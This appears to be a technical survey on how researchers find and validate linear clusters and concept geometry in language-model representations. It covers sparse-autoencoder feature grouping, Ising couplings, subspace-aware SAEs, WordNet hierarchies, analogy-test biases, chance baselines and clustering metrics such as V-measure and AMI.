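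In these experiments, the researchers found the plane by using the names of the days as labels. In another experiment, they used the plane that the unsupervised search had found in layer 8 of Mistral, although they still needed labels to fit the circle within it. They measured the model's raw score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so lower numbers mean a stronger effect. In layer 8, the average was −2.01 with the SAE's plane and −2.58 with the labelled one. When they applied the same planes in layer 6, the average was −2.32 with the SAE's plane and 0.03 with the labelled one, which had practically stopped working. The search had therefore found a plane that the model uses and that is less specific to a single layer than the plane fitted with labels.

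### Features that fire in the same documents

Features can also be related through when they fire. Li and colleagues, whose search for parallelograms among SAE features had found mostly noise, grouped about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in this way. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features fired in each block. For two features, let m₁₁ be the number of blocks in which both fired, m₀₀ the number in which neither did, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one did. The phi coefficient is

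φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁• m₀• m•₁ m•₀)

where the terms under the root count the blocks in which each feature did or did not fire. If two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks, they should coincide in about 10 by chance, which gives φ = 0. If they coincide in 60, φ is 0.56.

Spectral clustering on these values gave very broad groups. With two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers.

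Li and colleagues then grouped the features again using only cosine similarity and measured how much the two groupings overlapped. The overlap was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. A linear classifier could also predict a feature's co-firing group from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. Coincidence can't explain these results, but with thousands of features even a modest overlap can be many standard deviations above chance. The groups are also broad topics, such as "code and mathematics", rather than families like the months.

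Block length affects which features look related. "Monday" and "Tuesday" often appear in the same 256 tokens, so their features may have a positive φ. But at any single token, the text usually names only one day, so the two features would rarely fire together. Measuring co-occurrence over long blocks therefore reveals shared topics, while measuring it at single tokens reveals how the representation of a concept is divided among features.

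### Three ways to cover a shape with features

Bhalla and colleagues studied features token by token. They assume that an activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional shapes, such as a circle for the day and a curve for the temperature. An SAE can represent one of these shapes in three ways:

| Regime | Features used for the shape | Features active on one input | Typical relation |
|---|---|---|---|
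| Compact capture | About as many as the shape's subspace has dimensions | All of them | Fire together |
| Shattering | Many, each covering a small patch | One or very few | Exclude one another |
| Dilution | Many, with overlapping patches | A subgroup that changes along the shape | Mixed |

In a small experiment with a circle by Engels and colleagues, an SAE with two features represented the circle compactly, while an SAE with ten features covered it in patches. Both arrangements can reconstruct the activations well, so we can't tell from a low reconstruction error which one an SAE has learned.

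Years in Llama 3.1 8B are a complicated example of a diluted shape. Most SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained had features for the last digit of the year, each of which fired once every ten years, and other features that carried information about the decade. A feature for years ending in 7 would fire together with one for the 1990s on "1997", but would rarely fire together with one for years ending in 8. A search only for features that fire together would therefore miss part of the family, and so would a search only for features that exclude one another.

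### What the sign of a coupling means

Simple correlations can also link features that have no direct relation. Suppose weather forecasts often mention both rain and weekdays. The features for "rain" and "Monday" will then fire together more often than chance, although they belong to different families. To separate direct from indirect links, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each feature i has a state sᵢ, which is +1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and the probability of a whole pattern of states is

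p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum is over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how features i and j are related once the states of all the other features are known. A positive coupling means that the two tend to be on or off together, a negative one that they tend to exclude each other, and zero that neither gives any further information about the other. With only two features and both h values at zero, a coupling of 1 makes them e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be in the same state as in different states. A coupling of −1 reverses the odds.

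In the forecast example, a feature for weather forecasts could have positive couplings with both "rain" and "Monday", which would leave the coupling between those two near zero. If the SAE has no forecast feature but forecasts still affect "rain" and "Monday", the model will account for their correlation by coupling them directly.

Bhalla and colleagues fitted the couplings by predicting each feature's state from the states of the others. They ignored the couplings' signs and ran a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks, which grouped strongly coupled features. Seven weekday features that never fire together can therefore form a group just as easily as two features that always do. They then used PCA to check whether a few directions accounted for most of the variation within each group.

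The signs then indicate which regime a group G is in. Its cohesion is the average sign of its couplings:

ρ(G) = average of sign(Jₐᵦ) over all pairs a, b in G

A value near +1 in a small group indicates compact capture, and a value near −1 in a large one indicates shattering. A large group with a value near 0 is diluted. Diluted groups are the hardest to find because they have no consistent pattern of couplings.

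Negative couplings also take a lot of data to detect. In an SAE with 32,768 features, 64 of which fire on each token, the average feature fires on one token in 512. Two unrelated features that each fire this often would fire together about four times in a million tokens, and about 2% of such pairs would never fire together. Since there are about 537 million pairs, millions would seem to exclude each other by chance in a sample of that size.

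### A test with 48 known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They made six versions of each of eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed each of the 48 shapes in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and made each data point by adding together one point from each of four shapes. Then they trained SAEs with 512 features, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once.

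The SAE was best at capturing shapes compactly when it could use about four features at once. When it could use fewer, unrelated groups of features shared the shapes, and when it could use many more, it covered each shape redundantly. The couplings matched the true shapes most clearly at about 8 to 16 active features. Rebuilding the data from the resulting groups recovered all eight kinds of shape, even where the SAE had not captured them compactly.

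The data suited the method because it had almost no noise, and because the four shapes in each data point were chosen at random, so no two shapes tended to occur together. Real concepts do tend to occur together, and the Ising model is meant to deal with that problem.

### Searching Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. They took shapes they had already found using labels, such as those for days, colours and temperatures, and measured how well the best few SAE features could rebuild each one. The fit kept improving as they used more features, well past the number of dimensions the shape needed. So on average, the SAEs were in the diluted regime, where grouping is hardest.

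The unsupervised search, run on one SAE with 32,768 features, found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which arranged scientific text by uncertainty, such as the degree of measurement error or imprecision.

The evidence for the new group is weaker than the evidence for weekdays because the researchers recognised its meaning by looking at it and did not test how changing it inside the model affects the output. The published groups are also selected examples, so they don't show how many of the groups found by the search are meaningful. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping features after training possible but unreliable, mainly because many features take part in more than one pattern.

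### Why cosine similarity worked for weekdays

Bhalla and colleagues compared Ising couplings with four other measures: cosine similarity, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, correlation between the features' strengths, and pointwise mutual information. Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed to separate them. The result for cosine similarity seems to contradict Engels and colleagues, who found weekdays and months using that measure alone.

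The comparison covered only three concepts (colours, days and temperature) with three features each, all chosen with the help of labels. This gives 9 pairs of features within concepts and 27 across concepts. The researchers judged the result by looking at a picture of the similarities. Conditional probability, which is much simpler than the Ising model, did about as well.

Using only three features per concept is a particular disadvantage for cosine similarity, because the method of Engels and colleagues depends on a chain of close neighbours. If n features lie evenly around a circle in a plane, neighbouring features have these cosines:

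| Features on the circle | Cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.87 |

With the cutoff of 0.5 from the Mistral search, a set of seven features would form a complete chain, but a set of three or four would have no links. Three features that together rebuild a shape well are likely to point in quite different directions, so the comparison probably left out the neighbours that would have connected them.

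The weekday features also had an advantage that not every concept shares, because they formed a cone and so had a common component. If this component is as long as the part on the circle, it raises the cosine between neighbours among seven evenly spaced features from 0.62 to 0.81, and the cosine between opposite features from −1 to 0.

Cosine similarity should therefore work when an SAE covers a shape with many closely spaced features and fail when it uses only a few, since two features at right angles can span a plane. Engels and colleagues suggested linking features if either their cosine or their Jaccard similarity is high. Jaccard similarity is the number of inputs on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. This rule would still miss mutually exclusive features that point in different directions, but a negative coupling could link them. Nobody has yet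 compared complete searches using the different measures on the same SAE.

### SAEs that learn subspaces directly

A newer approach is to avoid splitting the concept in the first place. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE replaces single features with groups of r directions. For an activation x, group k computes r coordinates,

aₖ = Eₖx

and the SAE keeps only the s groups whose coordinates have the greatest length ‖aₖ‖. It then rebuilds the activation as the sum of Dₖaₖ over those groups, where the columns of Dₖ are the group's directions. Training minimises the average of

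‖x − Σ Dₖaₖ‖² + λ Σ ‖DₖEₖ‖∗

where the last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs.

Sparsity applies only to whole groups of directions. A month's coordinates can be (1, 0) or (0.71, 0.71), and the length is 1 either way, so a point between two directions is no longer penalized more than a point on one of them. The coordinates can also be negative, so two directions are enough to cover a circle. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if the data contain only one concept, spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution puts all of it in one group, but they don't prove this for activations that mix several concepts.

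This kind of SAE combines the unions and sums distinguished earlier. Each activation is a sum of points from a few subspaces, and which subspaces are used varies between activations. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes the possible outputs as a union of sums of subspaces.

Dalili and Mahdavi trained one on GPT-2 Small with 4,096 groups of six directions, 20 of them active per token, and compared it with three ordinary types of SAE that had the same total number of directions:

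| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | Subspace-aware SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance kept after rebuilding | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption, first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Absorption, concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Predicting the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption occurs when a concept's main feature activates weakly or not at all because another feature partly replaces it, so lower is better. For example, a weekday feature might not fire on "Friday". The row for first letters counts only complete failures of the main features, while the row for families measures how much other features contribute on average. For member prediction, a classifier had to identify a member of a family, such as which weekday the text mentioned, using either one group of six coordinates or up to six ordinary features.

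The comparison of concept families somewhat favours the new method because it counts each group of six directions as one unit but counts ordinary features separately. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups from six directions to two, family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary SAE. The new method kept its advantage in the first-letter test, which scored single coordinates for every method. Its drawbacks are less accurate reconstruction and groups that are harder to describe in a sentence.

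The researchers also tested the groups in Mistral 7B. Removing the month group's subspace from the activation lowered the model's probability of naming a month from 86.1% to 40.9%, and adding a vector from that subspace on other prompts raised it from 5.6% to as much as 78.7%. The results for weekdays were similar, while random vectors and vectors from unrelated groups had little effect. As in most of these tests, the researchers used labels to pick the group.

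Groups still do not match concept families one to one. In Mistral, one group contained the full circle of months in calendar order, but eight groups responded to month names, compared with 77 features in an ordinary SAE. In GPT-2, one group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of a shared subspace.

### Blocks in vision models and artificial data

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed a similar method, the block-sparse featurizer, in three versions. The simplest keeps the k blocks with the greatest length. The Grassmannian version also requires the directions in each block to be at right angles and uses the same directions to read an activation and to rebuild it. The group lasso version shrinks every block's coordinates z to

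max(1 − θ/‖z‖, 0) · z

so that blocks shorter than the threshold θ disappear.

On artificial sums of known shapes, a single block accounted for 93–97% of a shape's variation, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. A mixture of factor analyzers broke the shapes up or collapsed them, as expected from a union model. In real vision models, the blocks revealed a continuous family of curves at different angles in InceptionV1 and families for lighting and shadows in DINOv3. Most concepts had two to four dimensions. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) also concludes that most concepts in the models it studied have more than one dimension. Language models may differ, since images contain many continuous quantities, such as angle and brightness.

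An independent test compared this approach with grouping features after training. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, used 128 artificial shapes, half of them lines and half curved, and added four together for each data point. In one version of the data the shapes occurred independently, and in the other some tended to occur together. The scores are the average share of a shape's variation that each method recovered:

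| Method | Independent shapes | Shapes that occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, single features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE features grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE features grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping features afterwards recovered much of the structure but worked less well when different shapes occurred together, because the groups mixed them. Partial correlation was more robust than ValuePCA, probably because it accounts for the other features, as the Ising model does. The table does not include the Ising model. Jerpelea and Ananthram had little success with a similar analysis of SAEs from vision models.

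Blocks reduce splitting but don't eliminate it. Some shapes ended up in two blocks at nearly right angles to each other, even when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes. To reduce this further, Jerpelea and Ananthram go through the blocks from strongest to weakest on each data point and skip any block that overlaps too much with one already chosen. On the harder data, this raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

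The opposite error occurs when a block has more dimensions than a concept needs. Three-dimensional blocks sometimes absorbed up to three unrelated lines each. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but in every version they tested, the shapes did not end up in blocks of the right size. A search for linear clusters would need to solve this problem, since clusters differ in dimension. On real activations from the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were still split among several blocks, so the blocks would also need to be grouped.

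## How can a real linear cluster be told from a chance one?

Every method described so far would also return groups from a table of random numbers. K-means would split the numbers into clusters, PCA would find the main directions of each cluster, and some clusters would happen to have an unusually good linear fit. A good linear fit is evidence of a category only if it is better than the fit that chance produces under the same conditions.

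### How much structure random vectors have

Small groups start with a large advantage, because any k + 1 points fit a k-dimensional flat exactly. For N random points in a space with thousands of dimensions, the share of the variation that the first k principal components capture is about

k / (N − 1)

In a high-dimensional space, the top two principal components of seven random points capture about a third of their variation. So if a plane captures 35% of the variation among the days of the week, the days lie no closer to a plane than seven random points would.

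This formula assumes that vectors vary equally in all directions, but a model's vectors rarely do. Suppose half of the variation in a vocabulary lies along one direction, such as one that tracks word length, and the rest is spread over thousands of others. Two components then capture nearly two thirds of the variation among seven random words. A fair baseline should therefore use the vectors of random words from the same model rather than artificial random vectors.

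When one direction dominates, a linear model can also fit well even if the vectors don't encode one of the concepts. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives an example in which each vector is supposed to be the sum of two parts, one for each of two concepts. The sum fits with an R² of 0.991 (1 is perfect), although the vectors contain no information about the second concept, because the first accounts for nearly all the variance. After whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, R² falls to 0.564. That is still far above zero, so a whitened score also needs a baseline.

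Angles have a chance level too. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. But the largest of n such cosines is close to

√(2 ln n / d)

Among ten thousand vectors, the most similar of the 50 million pairs should reach a similarity of about 0.09 by chance, six times the typical size. If the vectors vary in only 50 directions, the best pair reaches about 0.7. The formula gives 0.84 in this case, but it is accurate only when the result is small. A search that reports the most similar vectors will therefore return some even when their similarity is due to chance.

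The same is true of ordered lines. Seven random points have a 2 in 5,040 chance of falling in calendar order, forwards or backwards, along a given axis. Across 4,096 independent axes, this should happen between one and two times on average. A search that can use any direction, not only the axes, will always succeed, since every ordering of seven points in general position appears along some direction.

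### The causal inner product

The main dispute about chance geometry concerns hierarchies, such as birds and mammals within animals. The dispute depends on how one measures angles, which training does not determine. Park and colleagues proposed choosing a measure that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. For example, one can change a word from English to French without changing whether it refers to a man or a woman, so the directions for language and gender should be at right angles. They call such a measure a causal inner product.

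To compute one, they assume that if one picks a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one such concept reveals nothing about its value on the other. This leads to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance matrix of the model's unembedding vectors. The principle leaves d numbers undetermined, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they had no rule for choosing them.

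This formula is equivalent to whitening the vectors and then taking ordinary dot products. Whitening can make similar words look unrelated. In a vocabulary of four words at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), the first two have a cosine of 0.8. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, which moves them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), where their cosine is 0.

### Orthogonal hierarchies in WordNet

Park et al. used this measure to study categories. Ideally, every animal word has the same dot product with the vector for "animal", and every other word has a dot product of zero. Adding the vector to an activation then makes animals more likely without favouring mammals over birds. It follows that the step from a broad category to a narrower one is at right angles to the broad one:

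animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

For example, animal could be (1, 0, 0), mammal (1, 1, 0) and bird (1, 0, 1). Park et al. represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a polytope, a solid with one corner for each. The first version of the paper, from June 2024, emphasized simplices more. These are the simplest polytopes, such as triangles and tetrahedra (Park et al.).

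They tested this on Gemma 2B, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet that each had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. A form of linear discriminant analysis gave a vector for each category. The difference between a child category's vector and its parent's was nearly orthogonal to the parent's vector, as predicted. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the model's score for animal words relative to plant words by 5.13, while the average change for reptiles relative to mammals was −0.06. These numbers follow directly from the dot products between the vectors, though, so they are not a separate test of the model's behaviour.

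### The same shapes from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that these right angles and simplices appear almost everywhere. They ran Park et al.'s code on five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects, and got the same shapes. The shapes also appeared for animals after they replaced Gemma's vectors with random, untrained ones. In a test with emotions, words for joy clustered around zero on the sadness axis, though one might expect opposites to have negative values.

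Their explanation begins with a model that has at least as many dimensions as words. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that whitening can make all the word vectors in such a model orthogonal, and the predicted relations then hold for any made-up hierarchy. Call the letters a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its members, then

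blegg · lant = ⅓ and blegg · blegg = ⅓

so blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0, although neither category means anything. (The original uses the sum of the three letters instead of the average, which gives −2, but the argument works with averages.) Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make them all orthogonal. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have cosines of only about 0.02, so most relations should still hold approximately.

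The simplices need even less explanation, because any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. A random vector also almost never falls inside a polytope with a modest number of corners, because the polytope has no thickness in nearly all of the space's dimensions.

The size of a simplex may still be informative. A reader commenting on the first version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, described repeating the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary. The random groups also formed simplices, but closer to the centre than the animal groups. This makes sense because the average of 100 unrelated whitened vectors is about a tenth as long as a single one, while vectors for related words partly point the same way, so their average is longer.

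### Park et al.'s reply and new controls

Kiho Park agreed in the comments that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, but he objected to the emotion plot because it did not use an estimated vector for joy. When he estimated one from the critics' word lists, joy and sadness had a cosine of 0.22. Sadness had a cosine of 0.68 with the difference between sadness and joy, which is far from a right angle. The critics also reported an argument from their correspondence that the theory does not predict that joy and sadness are opposites, because some contexts make both more likely. The critics still worried about what this would mean for steering a model away from sadness.

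The revised paper added several controls. One replaces each category's parent with a random category, which moves the cosine between parent and child − parent far from zero. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial. If a child c and a random parent p are unrelated, then c·p ≈ 0, so

p · (c − p) ≈ −‖p‖²

which is negative for any unrelated vectors. If the two have equal lengths, the cosine is about −0.71. The control therefore shows only that real parents and children are not orthogonal to each other.

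Another control shuffles the vectors among the words, so "mammal" might contain the vectors for "sandwich" and "running", and "animal" would contain those two and others. The right angles still appeared because, as with the bleggs, the child concept's words are also in the parent concept.

To remove this effect, Park et al. estimated each category from a separate random sample of 70% of its words. The real categories stayed close to orthogonal, unlike the shuffled ones. However, the sampling itself can produce a cosine near −0.2, a value Park et al. call highly non-trivial in so many dimensions. If the words are orthogonal and the child has half of the parent's words, averaging two separate 70% samples gives a cosine of about −0.24.

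Real categories avoid this effect if their words have enough in common, but an arbitrary subcategory of such words would avoid it too. Suppose 100 animal words have an average cosine of 0.1 with one another, and we randomly label half of them "mammals". The same calculation gives about −0.08, much closer to zero than −0.24. So the surviving right angles are good evidence that animal words have something in common, but weak evidence that the model distinguishes mammals from other animals. A more direct control would compare real subcategories with random subsets of the same parent category.

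Two other results in the revised paper are stronger evidence for real categories. Words left out of the fit had projections near 1 on their category's vector, as the theory predicts, while random words were near 0. After shuffling, the left-out words were also near 0. Sibling categories, such as birds and mammals, also had similar vectors in the real data but not in the shuffled data. Shared words can't explain this similarity, because sibling categories mostly contain different words.

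In their ICLR 2025 poster, Golechha and colleagues still maintain that random data give similar results. They are right that the polytopes and most of the right angles are not evidence of categories, but their nonsense groups do not explain why a category's vector predicts words that were not used to compute it.

The right angles disappear without whitening. Park et al. take this as support for the causal inner product, while the critics argue that whitening creates the pattern. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) offers some separate support for whitening, reporting that SAEs trained on unwhitened vectors found no meaningful features.

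### A hierarchy from word counts alone

A real pattern can also come from word co-occurrence, without a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words close together in WordNet appear together more often in text, and that the excess over chance falls roughly exponentially with each step between them. If this excess depended only on the number of steps, the main principal components would split a symmetrical hierarchy from broad to narrow. The first component would be roughly constant, the next would separate plants from animals, and later ones would separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

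They tested this on many small hierarchies of 15 words, comparing the k main directions in the real vectors, U, with the predicted ones, V:

g(k) = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

This score is 1 for a perfect match and about k/15 for random directions. Word2vec and Gemma 2B scored well above hierarchies with shuffled words. Vectors computed from the exponential formula alone also approximately reproduced Park et al.'s right angles. Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchy in the vectors is real but could come entirely from which words appear together.

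### How analogy tests inflate success

Word analogies were the first popular evidence for shared offsets, but this evidence looks stronger than it is because the test excludes the question's own words from the possible answers.

Fournier and colleagues measured how accuracy on BATS changes when the input words are allowed as answers. For inflections such as plurals, it dropped from 68.6% to 9.9% in word2vec, from 64.5% to 22.4% in GloVe, and from 50.3% to 0.1% in dict2vec. For encyclopedic relations, such as capitals and animal sounds, it rose slightly in word2vec, from 19.8% to 20.3%. A likely reason is that some pairs in these relations have the same answer, so banning the input words can ban the correct one.

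They also worked out when the correct answer beats the starting word, for example when "Beijing" beats "China" in an analogy with France and Paris. If all words have vectors of length 1, b is "China", b* is "Beijing", and o₁ and o₂ are the offsets for France and China, then "Beijing" beats "China" only if

o₁·o₂ > 1 − b·b*

If the words in one pair are as similar to each other as the words in the other, the squared length of each offset is 2(1 − b·b*), and the correct answer b* scores higher than the starting word b only when the cosine between the offsets is above ½. The average cosine in word2vec is about 0.3 for inflections and lower for other relations, so the starting word usually scores higher. Excluding it removes this requirement, and the correct answer then only has to outscore words that are mostly farther away.

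### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

Fournier and colleagues' two scores avoid this problem by comparing the offsets directly. The offset concentration score is the average cosine between all pairs of offsets in a relation,

OCS = Σ oᵢ·oⱼ / (N(N − 1)), for i ≠ j

where each of the N offsets has length 1. The pairing consistency score (PCS), which compares these cosines with those for shuffled partners, is 0.5 if the pairing makes no difference. The table shows averages for word2vec on the four types of relation in BATS:

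| Word pairs | Inflections | Derived words | Encyclopedic facts | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs, OCS | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Shuffled partners, OCS | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Partners from another type of relation, OCS | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
| True pairs, PCS | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

Random word pairs had a concentration of 0.000, so almost any real relation looks impressive by comparison. But for encyclopedic facts, shuffling the partners preserves most of the concentration, and mismatched pairs, such as countries with past-tense verbs, can score higher than true ones. The offsets in these encyclopedic relations are parallel mainly because they run between the same two regions of the space. The evidence for a shared offset is much stronger for inflections.

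The scores can also change which model looks best. ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set of embeddings built from a database of facts as well as text, got only 36.0% of the inflection analogies right, but its pairing consistency was 0.924, the highest of the six sets tested.

The way a study averages its cosines matters too. The average cosine between the offsets and their own mean direction is about

√(1/N + (N − 1)/N · OCS)

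Even for 50 offsets with no common direction, the average cosine similarity between an offset and the cluster's mean is 0.14, because each offset contributes to the mean. A study that measures similarity to the mean will therefore get higher values than one that compares the offsets with each other.

### Fair comparisons for a search

Shuffling tests whether partners belong together, but a group without pairs needs random groups for comparison. These should match the real group in size, because small groups fit lines and planes more easily, and in word frequency. If a model places rare words in one part of the space, a group of rare words will be close together whatever the words mean. To build a matched random group, one can sort the vocabulary into frequency bands and replace each member of the real group with a random word from the same band, preferably with the same part of speech and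 number of tokens.

If m of R random groups fit at least as well as the real one, the estimated probability of such a fit by chance is

p = (m + 1) / (R + 1)

A cluster's p-value is too low if the search chose that cluster because it fits well. Even if all 1,000 clusters in a search are meaningless, the best one will typically have a p-value near 0.001. The simplest correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of clusters tried, which gives an upper limit on the probability that any of them would fit so well by chance. That number includes clusters from any other layers and settings the researcher tried.

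This correction makes small clusters very hard to confirm. Five pairs have only 120 possible pairings, so a shuffle test can't give a p-value below 0.008. To stay below 0.05 after being multiplied by 1,000, the p-value has to be under 0.00005, which requires at least eight pairs and 20,000 shuffles.

A less strict method is to run the entire search again on scrambled vectors. One can rotate the vectors to their principal components and shuffle each coordinate separately among the words. This keeps the variation in every direction but breaks up the groups. If the search finds 120 clusters above some cutoff in the real data and 30 in the scrambled data, about a quarter of the 120 are probably false. This comparison accounts for the search having selected the best clusters, while a test on a single finished cluster does not.

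Held-out members give the cleanest test, but only if they are removed before the search. If the program chose a word because it lay near a line, leaving that word out of the final PCA doesn't make it independent evidence.

### Checking one invented cluster

Suppose a program searches half of a model's vocabulary and returns 1,000 clusters of offsets. One has 12 pairs, including dog → puppy and cat → kitten, and seems to mean "animal to its young". Its offsets have an average cosine of 0.60 with the cluster's mean direction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 12 unrelated offsets would average 0.29 and the offset concentration is only 0.30.

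The researcher compares the cluster with 99,999 sets of random word pairs, matched for frequency, and with 99,999 versions of the cluster in which its word partners are shuffled. The shuffled versions have an average concentration of 0.21, which means much of the cluster's own 0.30 comes from the regions where its words lie.

For the third test, the researcher writes down six more pairs from the unused half of the vocabulary, such as horse → foal, before looking at their vectors. The program then matches the six animals one to one with the six young, making the offsets as parallel as possible to the cluster's mean direction. The researcher does this only for the 20 most promising clusters, chosen without the unused words.

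| Test | Result | p | Clusters tested | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched random pairs | None reaches 0.30 | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Shuffled partners | 40 reach 0.30 | 0.00041 | 1,000 | 0.41 |
| New pairs | All six correct | 1/720 = 0.0014 | 20 | 0.03 |

The cluster does much better than random words, so the offsets have a common direction. The shuffle test doesn't show that each animal goes with its own young. Its p-value of 0.00041 would look convincing for a single relation chosen in advance, but not for one of 1,000. The p-value is also probably too low, because the search picked pairs that were already nearly parallel.

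The new pairs provide evidence for the relation despite their higher uncorrected p, because the search never used them and the correction is much smaller. If only four of the six were correct, p would be 16/720, or 0.022, before correction and 0.44 after it.

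## What would count as success?

A group that beats its chance baseline has some structure, but that structure may come from spelling, word frequency or the method. Six kinds of test can help show that the group is a real semantic category: recovering groups planted in artificial data, matching known categories, having a name that people can confirm, predicting new members, turning up again in other searches, and changing the model's behaviour as expected. These are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, although a group can pass a later test and fail an earlier one. For example, a direction may change a model's output even if nobody can say what it stands for.

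### Recovering planted groups

Researchers can test a method on artificial data, where they know the right answer. If the method finds the groups they planted, it works on data that meet its assumptions. But researchers usually design such data with the method in mind, and a language model's vectors may not meet the same assumptions.

Failure on artificial data can be more informative than success, because a method that misses a group in clean artificial data will probably miss it in a model too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) planted 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed anywhere in the space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight directions. SAEs with different random starting weights recovered the 80 scattered directions almost perfectly, but the directions in the plane reappeared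 from one SAE to another only about 25% of the time. The plane itself still matched across SAEs better than chance.

### Measuring agreement with known categories

The usual next step is to compare the clusters with a list such as WordNet. The simplest score is purity, the share of words that belong to their cluster's most common category. A search can get a perfect purity of 1 by putting every word in its own cluster.

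The V-measure also penalises splitting a category. It uses entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which measures how uncertain one is about a random word's category (C) or cluster (K). H(C|K) is the uncertainty about the category that remains once the cluster is known. The two parts of the score are

homogeneity h = 1 − H(C|K) / H(C)

completeness c = 1 − H(K|C) / H(K)

and V = 2hc / (h + c). Homogeneity is 1 if no cluster mixes categories, and completeness is 1 if no category is spread over several clusters.

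The V-measure still rises by chance as the number of clusters grows. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max(H(C), H(K)) − E[I])

Here I = H(C) − H(C|K) is how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the category, and E[I] is the average of I when words are assigned at random to clusters of the same sizes. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) uses this version to compare how people and a language model grouped the same utterances. The score is negative if the agreement is worse than chance.

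Suppose the list has two categories, animals (dog, horse, trout, shark) and plants (oak, rose, water lily, seagrass). Five possible search results get these scores:

| Clusters | Purity | V-measure | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals; plants | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Land animals; fish; land plants; water plants | 1 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Eight single words | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Animals; plants, with one of each swapped | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
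| Lives on land; lives in water | 0.50 | 0 | −0.13 |

The second result contains no mistakes and is more detailed than the list, but its AMI is only 0.36. The last result separates the words by a real property but scores below chance because that property cuts across the categories on the list.

### Why a good match can mislead

Scoring a search by how well its groups match human categories penalises discoveries, because any group missing from those categories counts as an error. The group that Bhalla and colleagues found for scientific uncertainty would lower a search's score against WordNet, as would many of the clusters that Dalvi and colleagues' annotators judged meaningful.

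A search could also get a perfect score on this test by returning exactly the categories on the list, without finding anything new. Some categories are so easy to recover that the test barely separates good methods from poor ones, as word2vec's results in the comparison by Shani and colleagues suggest.

A model's vector space also contains tighter groups than human categories. Shani and colleagues scored groupings by adding how much a group's label narrows down which item it contains to how widely the group's members spread around their average. Lower totals are better, and the clusters k-means found in the models' vectors scored lower than the human categories. This is partly because k-means searches for groups with little spread. Still, the result implies that a search for the best geometric groups should sometimes disagree with people.

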